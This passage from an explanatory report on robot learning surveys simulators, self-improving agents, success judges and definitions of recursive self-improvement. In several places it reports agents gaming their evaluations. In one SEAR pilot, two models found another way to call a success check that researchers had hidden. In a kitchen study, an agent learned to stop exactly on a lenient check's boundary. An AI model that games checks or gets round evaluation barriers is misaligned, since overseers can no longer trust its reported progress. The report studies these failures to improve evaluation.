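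The case for an accurate simulator is strongest where small physical errors decide the outcome. *D-REX* (2026), a paper on grasping with robot hands, argues that tasks with a lot of contact need accurate values for quantities such as mass and friction, and that randomization alone may miss important constraints. In *RoboBuilder*, public data and estimates suggested that a friction pin could hold a load of 24.5 newton-millimetres. The agent requested a bench test, which gave 4.5. Robots designed around the first figure would have joints less than a fifth as strong as expected.

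Better measurements and corrections from video made a large difference there. None of the 15 robots that passed in the original simulator crossed a real course, whereas 73% of new designs that passed in the corrected simulator crossed one at the two easier levels. The figure rose to 93% after the agents saw the failures and redesigned the robots. This second rise is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than the first, because a second attempt would probably have helped some robots succeed anyway and the agents changed the simulator again in only some cases.

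Some developers expect accurate simulation to take over most robot training. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, bets that reinforcement learning for robots will succeed by reconstructing real scenes in conventional simulators, training there and then returning to the real robot. World Labs (2026), describing its own product in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies*, claims that its simulations let robots learn complex manipulation with no real training data and then work reliably for hours.

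Varying the simulation may make up for some of its inaccuracy. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* reports that MolmoBot learned to pick up objects and open drawers and doors without real training data. Ranjay Krishna of the research institute Ai2 attributes the smaller sim-to-real gap to hugely increasing the variety of simulated scenes, objects and camera conditions. *D-REX* treats accurate digital twins and randomization as complementary.

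The two sides disagree partly because they have different uses of a simulator in mind. A policy transferred directly from simulation to the robot carries over the simulator's errors, so the simulator must be accurate or the training must cover a wide enough range of conditions. SimEX can tolerate larger errors because the next real trial can expose a bad repair. Its own results support this narrower claim. The simulation-only method, which started with the same rough simulator but used no real trials, succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts on the robot.

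Access to real trials doesn't guarantee success, though. In the tests with a stand-in simulator, full SimEX folded a towel in half in only 11 of 25 attempts when the towel started too far left, and in 8 of 25 when it started at an angle. Cloth is hard to simulate, and the result depends heavily on where the gripper takes hold. Five trials may be too few to correct a simulator for such a task, or the agent may have needed better control code. Giving the agent a more accurate cloth simulator and the same five trials would help show which explanation is right.

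## How can one tell whether such a system is learning or only trying more often?

SimEX builds several repairs for each failure and keeps the most promising one, so some of its success may come from the number of repairs it builds. The same could be true of any system that produces many versions and selects among them. Suppose an agent never improves, and each control program it writes has a 20% chance of solving a task. The probability that at least one program has worked is 49% after three programs and 89% after ten. A graph of tasks solved so far would climb steeply even though later programs were no better than earlier ones.

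Small experiments can produce a rising success curve by chance. *ETA* (2026) gave a robot agent three rounds on ten simulated tasks and let it save written experience between rounds. In one run the agent solved zero, one and then zero tasks, and in another zero, zero and then three. The second run alone would look like learning. In a separate test on three tasks, with starting conditions the agent had not practised, it failed all 30 attempts with saved experience and all 30 without it.

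### Five other explanations

The *SEAR* benchmark (Self-Evolving Agentic Robotics; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has controls for five things that can raise a success rate even when the robot has gained no useful experience.

| Other explanation | Control in SEAR |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Compare one long session with the best of three short ones, and runs that inherit saved experience with runs that don't |
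| Familiar tasks | Test on starting states the agent never saw, then on changed scenes, new tasks and a new simulator |
| Privileged information | Have a separate judge grade the finished policy, using data and code outside the agent's reach |
| Luck | Repeat the whole run three times, including the saved experience |
| A larger budget | Give every version the same development time, and record its computing costs |

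A common problem is testing a system on the tasks it has practised. *RoboRSI* (2026), for example, measures most of its gains on the tasks its agent is improving on. Its more informative result comes from testing the finished skills on altered tasks with self-improvement switched off.

SEAR covers 330 simulated tasks in two physics engines and five tasks on a real two-armed robot. Five language models worked in simulation and three on the robot; only Claude Opus 5 did both. In the main mode, the agent writes a program that serves as the policy. The language model's weights never change, but after each task the agent saves useful code and notes in a library for use in the next task.

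An agent normally gets one hour per simulated task, or two on RoboLab, the hardest group. It can practise freely on one set of starting states and receives the judge's scores on a second set. The judge then runs the final test of ten attempts on a third set, which the agent has never seen.

The separation between agent and judge was imperfect. In 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs, Opus read scene files that describe the objects' geometry. The rules allowed this, but a physical robot has no such files. In an early pilot, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's success check, but two models found another way to call it within a single session. Wang and colleagues conclude that the only way to test such a barrier is to try to break it.

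### One long session or three short ones?

If an agent learns from its failures, one two-hour session should beat three separate 40-minute sessions that start from nothing. SEAR runs both and keeps the short session that scores best on the second set of starting states. The table shows success rates on RoboLab in the final test.

| Model | Median time to first success | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with its own library |
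|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 min | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 min | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 88 min | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 min | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash usually found their first success within 40 minutes, and three restarts worked slightly better for them than one long session. Opus and Kimi K3 usually needed longer, so their short sessions often ended before anything worked.

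That pattern could come from learning within a session, but a simpler explanation is that some models need more time to finish a program. Kimi K3 submitted a policy in 68% of its two-hour sessions but only 10% of its 40-minute ones. The agents on RoboLab were not told how long they had, so some of the short sessions may have failed because the agent was still investigating when time ran out.

Selecting among repeated sessions works well when there is enough computing time. On RoboLab, running three full-length sessions and choosing one by its validation score raised success by 15 percentage points over a single session, using three times the budget and no inherited experience. Opus gained only 6.1 points there from its library.

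### What an inherited library adds

To measure the effect of saved experience, SEAR compares full-length sessions that differ only in whether the agent inherits a library. Across 25 combinations of model and task group, the gain depended on how well the model did without one:

| Success without a library | Combinations | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 2 | 3.0 points |
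| 30 to 80% | 15 | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 8 | 0.9 points |

A model has little left to gain if it nearly always succeeds, and it writes little worth saving if it nearly always fails. The middle figure is an average raised by one extreme case, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 46.6 points on tasks with hidden hardware faults. Without that case, it would be about 9.5.

The comparison gives agents with and without a library the same time on the current task, but the library contains work from earlier tasks. Before its first RoboLab task, an agent with a library had worked through 207 other tasks, with up to an hour for each. The gain is real for someone who already has the library, but the comparison doesn't count the time spent building it.

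Some of the apparent gain from a library would have come from running the agent again without one. Wang and colleagues looked at 276 cases in which a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. A run with a library then had some success in 32.5% of those cases, compared with 22.5% for a third run without one. Another try therefore matched more than two thirds of the apparent gain, which leaves about 10 percentage points for the library.

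Whether a library helps depends on its contents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, 42.4% with its own, 60.6% with one written by Opus, and 55.7% with one written by Kimi K3. For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol received the other model's library as it stood before that model attempted the task, so the library could not contain a solution from that attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved methods for locating objects, including thresholds that it kept adjusting after they failed in new scenes. Kimi K3 had saved ways to control the gripper and align it with an object. In one task, without a saved library, its program pressed the fingers down onto a banana and failed all ten tests. With a grasping routine saved from an earlier banana task, the program passed all ten.

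The swap shows that saved code can transfer skill from one model to another. It also shows that an agent can accumulate experience over hundreds of tasks and perform slightly worse as a result.

### How far the experience reaches

Opus's programs averaged 87.8% on new starting states of practised tasks and 59.7% when the scene or the robot's hardware changed. The average fell to 33.3% on new tasks in the same simulator and 28.7% in a new simulator. The last two averages reflect both greater distance from the practised tasks and a different procedure, in which the agent had to practise without task instructions or a judge and then write one final program.

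One experiment from this part of SEAR gives unusually direct evidence of learning. Opus explored RoboLab scenes without knowing the test tasks and developed a single general program that turned instructions into calls to shared routines. The researchers saved the program at four points and tested each version, unchanged, on the same 44 tasks.

Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6%. On 12 scenes that the agent had never explored, it rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. Repeated attempts at those scenes cannot explain the rise, because the agent made none. Its grasping routines had probably improved in other scenes. This was only one run, with a single layout for each task.

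### When the agent trains a neural policy

SEAR also has a mode that changes weights. An Opus agent writes control programs, uses them to collect successful demonstrations, and fine-tunes a vision-language-action model called π0.5 on the recordings. The agent decides which data to collect and how to train, but the model learns only by imitating the agent's programs.

| Task group | Programs | Fine-tuned VLA |
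|---|---|---|
| robosuite (7 tasks) | 97.1% | 61.0% |
| LIBERO (40) | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO (160) | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| RoboLab (105) | 68.0% | 47.2% |

The VLA matched code on the two groups where the agent could collect plenty of demonstrations. RoboLab's slow simulator yielded about 70 teacher attempts per hour, compared with 490 on LIBERO. RoboLab tasks with 1 to 49 successful demonstrations averaged 20.8%, while tasks with 300 or more averaged 94.0%.

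Part of that difference arises because harder tasks produce fewer successes to record. Among tasks whose teacher program succeeded at least 90% of the time, the averages were 40% with fewer than 50 demonstrations and 94% with 300 or more. The number of demonstrations still seems to matter, though these averages come from only four and five tasks, respectively.

Even with a reliable teacher and at least 100 demonstrations, the VLA often failed at longer tasks, which give a small error more time to grow. It succeeded about 76% of the time when it had to place one object and about 35% when it had to place two or more.

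The neural policy's one clear advantage was that it succeeded more often after the researchers moved the main camera. Its success rate was still 69%, while the programs' fell to 9% because they converted image positions into robot coordinates using the old camera position. The programs did well under hardware faults that didn't affect this camera, because they located the object again before each movement.

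SEAR lets the agent carry code and notes, including notes on how to run the training, over to the next group of tasks, but not trained weights or data. With those notes, the VLA scored 94.0% on LIBERO, the same as without them. It did 1.8 points worse on LIBERO-PRO and 4.1 points better on RoboLab. Each figure comes from a single run, so there is little evidence yet that the agent became better at training policies. SEAR also does not test what would happen if the weights themselves accumulated experience.

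### How a mistake becomes permanent

An agent that saves a wrong conclusion may never test it again. In one run without a judge, Opus had to write its own check for whether an object had reached its target. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts, including three failures. In all three failures the object had not moved, so the calibration never tested whether the check could tell a correct placement from a bad one.

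The check later passed 699 rollouts, 91% of them incorrectly. It also controlled when the agent stopped, so 637 rollouts ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent saved the verdict as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Smaller mistakes can last just as long. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 limited its reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres, but the program kept the limit and failed both test scenes that went beyond it. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful outcomes on hardware. None of the scenes was physically impossible, and they traced 87 of the outcomes to limits or rules that the agents had written themselves, often after a single bad experience.

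The agents learned and retained lessons from experience, but they had no procedure for finding out which were false or too broad.

### Easy practice on a real robot

In simulation, a program can return every object to a chosen starting position. On SEAR's physical robot, the agents had to reset the scene themselves, so their resets determined what they practised. They had up to 12 hours per task, but practice on four of the five tasks ended early, after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes for the final test.

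Six practice runs reached ten consecutive successes, but only one of the resulting policies then succeeded in all ten test scenes. Two scored 4 out of 10, with partial successes counting as half. A streak was still a useful sign, since policies that achieved a streak averaged 67% in the final test, compared with 38% for policies that ran out of time.

Practice differed most clearly from the test in Push-T, the block-pushing task that *ENPIRE* also used. Only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts started with the block more than 90 degrees from its target, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. When Opus practised standing cups upright, it knocked one off the table in the third hour. Its next 169 attempts, including the ten successes that ended practice, used only two cups.

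The agents did not have to seek out easy positions for this to happen. A reset that reliably leaves an object within reach is a good reset, but it also removes situations where reaching is difficult.

Some failures came from freezing the program rather than from poor practice. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% with frozen programs, but 88.0% in a separate live mode, in which it looked at the scene and chose each command itself, so it could notice and correct mistakes. Live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for frozen programs, and the live mode was tested on only five scenes per task. All the hardware results come from one practice run per agent and mode.

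### How reliable are the judges?

Controls for luck and extra attempts help little if the judge cannot recognize success. A simulator can read an object's exact position, but on real robots, developers increasingly ask a vision-language model to judge success from a recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources.

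The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had the balanced accuracy of 0.77 mentioned earlier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognizes. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on small contacts between parts. The judges did much better when a large movement of an object showed the outcome.

An invented example shows what a score of 0.77 does to a learning curve. If p is the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

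measured success = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose a judge labels 85% of successful attempts and 31% of failed ones as successes, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time will then have a measured success rate of 47%. If the true rate rises to 50%, the measured rate rises only to 58%, so a 20-point improvement appears as about 11 points.

The measured rate can also reach 58% if the true rate stays at 30% but the policy's failures become more convincing, so that the judge passes 46% of them instead of 31%. An agent that keeps whichever version scores best will select for both kinds of change. If the same judge were used to choose training data, 46% of the recordings it accepted from the original policy would be failures.

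Navasardyan and colleagues found that the judges tended to label attempts as successful when the images were unclear. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, but a model's output described the apple as visible inside it. Cropping the images to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797 but did not solve the problem with contacts.

All five judges that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were based on, two of them only marginally. One had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so it could have scored almost as well by calling every attempt a failure. The panel included none of the seven models from SEAR, and newer models may be better judges.

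A success check with direct access to the simulator can still be wrong, because someone has to define success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of those episodes, the check contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had not mentioned.

A wrong definition of success can also make failure look like progress. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) of the National University of Singapore ran coding agents for 123 rounds on simulated kitchen tasks. One check accepted any position within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In most of the successes at placing an object in a sink, the robot released the object and it happened to fall in.

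The agents' changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the main task, which was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. Counting accepted changes would have suggested steady progress. To keep the tests and other evaluation software reliable, people made about two repairs for every change the system accepted.

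## Is changing the training process a step toward recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement requires changes that help the system produce better changes later. The changes in Wang's simulated kitchen passed their tests, but passing tests does not by itself meet this requirement.

### From Good's machine to the Gödel machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument left open what such a machine would change in its own design and how it would determine that the new version was better.

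Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an answer in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself:

1. The program starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should collect.
2. While the problem-solving code runs, the proof searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more reward than continuing to search.
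3. When it finds a proof, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

The last step makes the design recursive, because a better proof searcher may find the next useful rewrite sooner. But requiring a proof is very demanding. A quadruped built this way would need axioms from which it could prove that a smaller energy penalty leads to longer walks on wet leaves, and nobody knows how to write them. Luo and colleagues note that more recent self-editing programs test each rewrite instead. Testing is much easier than finding a proof, but a bad change can pass the tests.

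Other researchers have built the self-reference into a neural network. Luo and colleagues describe a 2022 network that changes its own weights, including the weights that generate the changes. Its developers left measuring whether the network improves itself to future work.

The "self" in these proposals need not be a single machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word structurally, to mean only that the improvement process refers to itself.

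### The fixed rule at the top

Most systems avoid self-reference by adding another loop. Write x for everything the robot has learned to do, φ for its training process and D for its experience. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe one round of improvement as

xₜ₊₁ = U_φₜ(xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

In the first equation, the training process turns experience into a better policy. In the second, a rule R edits the training process. In Eureka, R consists of GPT-4, its prompts, and the program that runs the search.

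If R never changes, the system can change how it learns but not how it makes those changes. An engineer could add a rule that edits R, but the new rule would itself be fixed, and adding more rules above it would still leave the top one fixed. Standard meta-learning has this structure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes in a comparison of methods that the meta-learner can change how a model learns, but the meta-update rule stays fixed.

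The regress ends if the rule can modify itself. Coding agents make this practical because their prompts, notes and tools are files they can edit like any others.

Some part of the system still stays fixed, such as the programming language or the final test. Luo and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, as long as the component that produces the edits changes because of its earlier edits. For example, a reward-writing model can become a better editor when a fixed recipe fine-tunes it on records of its own good and bad rewards. If a programmer rewrites the editor every week instead, the editor changes, but the system is not improving itself.

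### Four requirements

A system that improves itself recursively has to meet four requirements:

1. Its editor changes as a result of the system's own experience.
2. Later rounds inherit the changed editor.
3. The changed editor makes better changes than the old one would have made with the same budget.
4. The process repeats, with each improved editor helping to produce a better successor.

Some published definitions are less strict. Han and colleagues call it "mechanistic" recursion when a system revises part of its training process and uses the revision in later training, even if R is fixed. A system would qualify if it trained its next policy with a reward that GPT-4 had rewritten. A separate, higher level requires evidence that the revised process trains more effectively.

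A change counts as inherited only if it affects what happens later. Wang and colleagues found that on the hardest group of tasks in the SEAR benchmark, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used code from its saved library in only 20% of its programs.

Requirement 3 needs a controlled comparison. Zhou and colleagues specify that both editors must start from the same policy and experience, have the same budget, and have their results scored by an evaluator that neither can read or change. Suppose one copy of a reward-writing model has notes from twenty earlier projects and another copy has none. Each gets the same untrained quadruped and 80 training runs. If policies trained with the first copy's rewards walk 50 metres before falling and those trained with the second's walk 40 metres, the notes have made the model a better editor.

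For requirement 4, Luo and colleagues propose a test with two controls. The editor with the notes now revises its own prompts and tools. The new version has to beat both the version that wrote it and the revision the same editor would write without its notes. In the example, the current editor reaches 50 metres. If the revision written with the notes reaches 56 metres and the one written without them reaches 52, the first revision passes. If both reach 56 metres, the improvement is real, but the notes did not contribute to it.

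### How gains add up

A simple model shows when repeated improvement levels off. Suppose the first round adds g points and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

for any r other than 1. With a first gain of 10 points, the totals look like this:

| r | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | In the long run |
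|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20.0 | Approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65.1 | Approaches 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 259.6 | Grows faster and faster |

When r is above 1, the gains grow until something else limits them. If the points are percentage points of success and the robot starts at 20%, the gains in the last row would take it past 100% in the sixth round, which is impossible. In practice, robot time, simulator accuracy or the judge's reliability might limit the gains even earlier.

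The value of r does not show whether the editor has improved. An editor that stays the same usually has an r below 1 because it finds the easy improvements first, but it can also make a large gain after several small ones, for example by fixing a bug that had been stopping every training run.

An improving editor can also have an r below 1. Suppose the first round raises a policy's success rate from 50% to 60%. Starting from 60%, the old editor would reach 64% in the next round, while the new editor reaches 65%. The gain has halved from 10 points to 5 because the remaining failures are harder to fix, but the new editor is better than the old one. Recursive self-improvement in this sense can level off, as ordinary optimization does.

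Zhou and colleagues describe the top level of their scale in two ways. Their introduction requires each update to bring a larger gain than the one before, which means an r above 1. Their formal definition only requires each new improvement procedure to outperform the previous one from the same starting point. The formal definition is the better test of recursion because it distinguishes a weak editor from a hard problem.

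*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field, not just robotics. The researchers find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but they find no evidence of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Software systems that edit their own editors

The evidence for those limited settings comes mostly from software, where a program can test a change in minutes and undo it completely. STOP (2023) starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP then runs this program on its own source code and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs.

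According to Luo and colleagues, STOP's improver got better at held-out tasks over a few rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models. The STOP paper says this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. A coding agent modifies its own program, and the system keeps an archive of versions that later modifications can start from. Progress continued when improved agents modified themselves, but soon slowed in a separate experiment where the original agent made every modification.

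This is good evidence for requirement 3, with some reservations. The same agent does the editing and solves the tasks, so its editing skill is hard to distinguish from general coding skill. The same benchmark was also used to choose the modifications and to measure progress, although the improvements carried over to a second benchmark and to other language models.

*Hyperagents* ran a similar comparison on reward design for a simulated quadruped robot. The median test score was 0.372 when the meta agent could improve itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed for the same number of rounds, with five runs of each. The researchers also moved the improved agents to a new domain, grading olympiad-level mathematics, with their meta agents frozen. The transferred agents improved by 0.630, while the initial agent did not improve. This suggests the meta agents had learned something general about making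 improvements.

| System | What the system can edit | What stayed fixed | Result of the closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves programs | The language model | With GPT-4, later versions did better on held-out tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own program | The language model | Progress soon slowed when the original agent made every edit |
| *Hyperagents* | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model | 0.372, against 0.213 with a fixed meta agent |
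| VERSE | The optimizer's prompts, skills, tools and notes | The model weights | 41.05% on held-out coding tasks, against 39.20% with a fixed optimizer |
| SpecRSI | The improver, by training it on completed searches | The rule that trains it | A gain of 6.9 points, against 5.7 with the original improver |

The last two differences are small, and VERSE had only one run per condition. VERSE's optimizer also needed a way to test its edits. When it revised itself without running any checks, none of its revisions beat the starting version in validation.

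An agent that is better at a task is not necessarily better at improving agents. In the AIDE² system, a fixed agent rewrote the code of a research agent, and the improvements carried over to four held-out benchmarks. But when the improved research agent took over the rewriting, the final result was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did it. The system's developers call this result inconclusive.

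The Huxley-Gödel Machine also reports that an agent's own benchmark score was only weakly related to how well its modified descendants did, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. A score pooled over the agent's descendants predicted this better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. A system that always keeps its best current performer may therefore discard a version that would have made better edits.

Some of these systems also let the judge change. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a new judge replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers. When the system designed rewards for a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped, the robot jumped 0.365 metres on average, compared with 0.306 metres when the judges stayed fixed. In both versions, the meta agent that makes the edits could itself be edited, so the comparison shows the benefit of improving the judge but doesn't show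 whether improving the meta agent helped.

### Applying the requirements to robots

Robot systems rarely meet even requirement 1. The table includes the self-trained optimizers, which never controlled a robot, because they are the clearest example of a learning rule affecting its own training.

| System | Editor | Does the editor change? | Do later rounds inherit the change? | Better edits at equal budget? | Does this repeat? |
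|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | A fixed rule with two thresholds | No | Nothing to inherit | No | No |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 | No | Nothing to inherit | No | No |
| Meta-learned adaptation | Gradient descent or an evolution strategy | No | Nothing to inherit | No | No |
| Self-trained optimizers | Other optimizers in the group | Yes | Yes | Likely, but without a matched comparison | For ten days; the later VeLO failed to retrain itself |
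| *ENPIRE* | Coding agents | Only their notes | In one test | Not measured | Not tested |
| SimEX | A coding agent | Only the simulator it uses to screen repairs | Yes, from trial to trial | Not measured separately | Not tested |
| SEAR | A language model with a library | Only the library | Yes, from task to task | Better control programs on average; little evidence of better training | Not tested |

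SimEX is a borderline case. Its toolbox holds code that controls the robot, so improving the toolbox improves the robot's behavior. The simulator, which the agent uses to choose among repairs, is part of the editing process, so correcting it could lead to better choices later. None of SimEX's ablations tested that effect separately.

SEAR comes closer to a controlled test because it compares sessions with and without a library. But the library contains both routines that the robot's programs call and notes that the agent reads while writing those programs, so a higher success rate could come from either. Testing a library with only the notes, or only the routines, would help show whether the agent got better at writing programs or had better routines to use.

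A few other robot systems change the information their editor uses. Luo and colleagues describe AURA, which stores earlier training plans, results and human feedback in a database and uses it to write new plans. Without the database, the share of its plans that could start training in simulation fell from 99% to 38%. Nobody has measured how much of the database's benefit comes from AURA's earlier plans and results and how much from the human feedback.

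EmbodiedRSI learns which memories to keep, based on how useful they are for later improvement. On new simulated household tasks, it succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% when it chose memories by a standard retrieval method. Both versions used memories, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the memories themselves improved the editor.

Of the systems tested on a physical arm, PhysEvo goes furthest toward recursive self-improvement, because its meta-agent can revise its own diagnostic tools. It succeeded in 84% of 25 trials on the real arm while it was still revising the robot's skills. In simulation, it averaged 62.0% on held-out layouts, compared with 47.2% for the best published comparison. The experiment would have to be repeated with the diagnostic tools frozen to show whether improving them contributed to these results.

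### No verified case in robotics

Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the robot studies they survey demonstrates recursive self-improvement in the physical world. They rate systems from L0 to L5. L0 systems either keep none of their own changes or depend on people during improvement. L1 systems improve the robot on one task, and L2 systems also change the improvement procedure. L3 and L4 match L1 and L2, except that the gains extend to other tasks. L5 also requires independent evidence that each revised procedure works better than the one before.

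The scale depends on what counts as another task. Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires, so lifting a cup from a table is the same task as lifting it from the top of a cabinet, but it becomes a different task if the robot first has to open the cabinet.

They apply this rule to the tests of seven systems and find that only two measure improvement across tasks. Eureka optimizes a separate reward for each of its 29 tasks and tests each policy on the task it was trained on. ENPIRE's pin-insertion agents also train and test on the same task. Eurekaverse tests its policy on new obstacle courses, but its published results don't show whether those courses require new sequences of skills.

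Luo and colleagues reached a similar result using different criteria. They examined 15 robot systems whose names, papers or project materials use the language of recursive self-improvement. In three of them, the editor's knowledge or tools change, but no experiment isolates a recursive gain.

These findings leave open whether the effect exists, because most of the studies never compared an improved editor with its earlier version. Such a comparison would also take a lot of robot time. Suppose policies from the old editor succeed 60% of the time and policies from the new one 65%. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 1,470 attempts per editor. At two minutes per attempt, that is 49 hours of robot time for each editor, before counting training or repeat runs. Detecting a jump from 60% to 80% would take only about 80 attempts per editor, so robot experiments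 can reveal a large recursive gain much sooner than a small one.

Zhou and colleagues' formal definition allows results from a physics simulator, as long as the changes depend on what happened when the simulated robot acted. Researchers could therefore look for small gains in simulation, where attempts take far fewer resources, and use the real robot to confirm the larger ones.

### What RoboRSI claims

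RoboRSI, which a team called Noematrix released in September 2026, changes a robot's skills without changing the editor that revises them, even though the system has recursion in its name. It divides the work among four language-model roles. A Manager breaks a job into tasks, a Planner writes a plan, an Engineer carries it out using the robot's skills, and a Reviewer diagnoses failures and proposes changes to the skills. The system accepts a change only after it passes a simulated task that checks for lost abilities. It also turns reliable sequences of actions into ordinary code.

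The *RoboRSI* project page reports that the number of tasks passed on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 32 to 83 out of 120 over ten rounds. A task counts as passed if any version of the system has ever succeeded at it, and the developers warn that these totals are not scores for one finished policy.

A count of tasks passed at least once can never fall, and it can rise even if the system learns nothing. If an agent had a 26.7% chance of passing each of the 120 tasks in every round, it would pass about 32 in the first round and would have passed about 115 at least once after ten independent rounds. The rise from 32 to 83 therefore doesn't prove that RoboRSI learned. The example doesn't prove that it learned nothing either, because real tasks differ in difficulty and some may be almost impossible.

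A more useful comparison is between the system with and without its saved code, on the same 120 tasks with five starting layouts each. The system succeeded in 174 of 600 attempts (29.0%) with the code and 129 (21.5%) without it. On 118 of the tasks, the saved code also reduced the typical number of tokens by 29.4% and the typical running time by 17.0%. These results support the claim that saved skills make the robot more capable and more efficient.

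RoboRSI's changes to its training process are little evidence of recursive self-improvement, because they are meant to improve the robot's skills. The described procedure does not revise the Reviewer or the rule for accepting changes. Luo and colleagues also classify RoboRSI as a system that improves behavior. To test requirement 3, researchers could give the same new failures to a Reviewer that has learned from hundreds of failures and to one that hasn't, then compare their repairs.

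### Do robot results improve the language model?

In DrEureka, ENPIRE, SimEX and SEAR, the language model receives results from the robot or simulator only as text or images. Reading them may help the model make a better edit, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Improvements in the model come from outside this process. For example, SimEX did better with Claude Fable 5.1 than with GPT-5.5, but that gain came from using a different company's model rather than from the robot's experience.

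In LMPC, a system from 2024, a person teaches a robot by chatting with a language model that turns the instructions into reward code. Luo and colleagues report that LMPC's developers fine-tuned the model's weights on records of past teaching sessions, after which a successful session on an unseen simulated task took 1.9 chat turns instead of 2.4. This is a small but direct example of robot teaching improving a language model that writes rewards.

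LMPC's language model still does not learn to improve training. Its reward code guides a controller that plans the robot's movements as the robot acts, so there is no policy training for the model to improve. People also designed the model's fine-tuning recipe, and what the model learned did not change that recipe.

DERL is closer to that goal, but works on text and mathematics. It trains a model to propose rewards, and scores each reward by how well the policies trained with it perform on validation tasks. The same method could in principle train a model to write rewards for robots, but every example requires a full round of training and testing. If one robot station needed two hours per reward, it would produce 12 examples a day, or about 4,400 in a year. That might be enough for some fine-tuning, but a year is a long time to wait for one improvement to the editor. Simulation would be much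 faster, although the model might then learn to write rewards that exploit the simulator's errors.

Saved notes can change an editor with less computation than training, and people can read and correct them. But they can also make the editor worse. Luo and colleagues report that in the video game Minecraft, experience from related tasks lowered an agent's success rate at the stage of making stone tools from 15% to 5%. Training on the same experience would not remove this risk, and a bad lesson would be harder to find and delete in a model's weights than in a file.

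### A decisive step or ordinary optimization?

Changing the training process may well be the decisive step toward recursive self-improvement, because a better training process can help every policy trained with it afterwards, while a better policy helps with the tasks it can perform. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed procedure limits what a system can gain, and that people usually have to redesign it when new tasks arrive. A system that could redesign its own procedure would take over that work. Luo and colleagues also see changes to the learning procedure as the point where recursive self-improvement in robots would begin.

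The opposing view is that such systems perform ordinary optimization on the training process. Engineers have long used automated machine learning to search over network designs and training settings, and few people would call a search over learning rates recursive self-improvement. Whether a system has an outer loop can also depend on what counts as part of the training algorithm. For example, the rule that widens the range of simulator settings in automatic domain randomization could be considered an outer loop or just part of the algorithm.

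The second view better describes automatic domain randomization and DrEureka. They search for better training conditions, but the search is no more capable at the end than at the start. The first view is right that recursion in robot training needs an editor with access to the training process. But access isn't enough, and the results from *Hyperagents* suggest that letting the editor improve itself adds something that a fixed editor does not.

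An intermediate form of feedback needs no change to the editor. When a coding agent makes training faster, it can run more experiments per day and may find the next improvement sooner. In a purely digital project, this could continue as long as the code can still be sped up.

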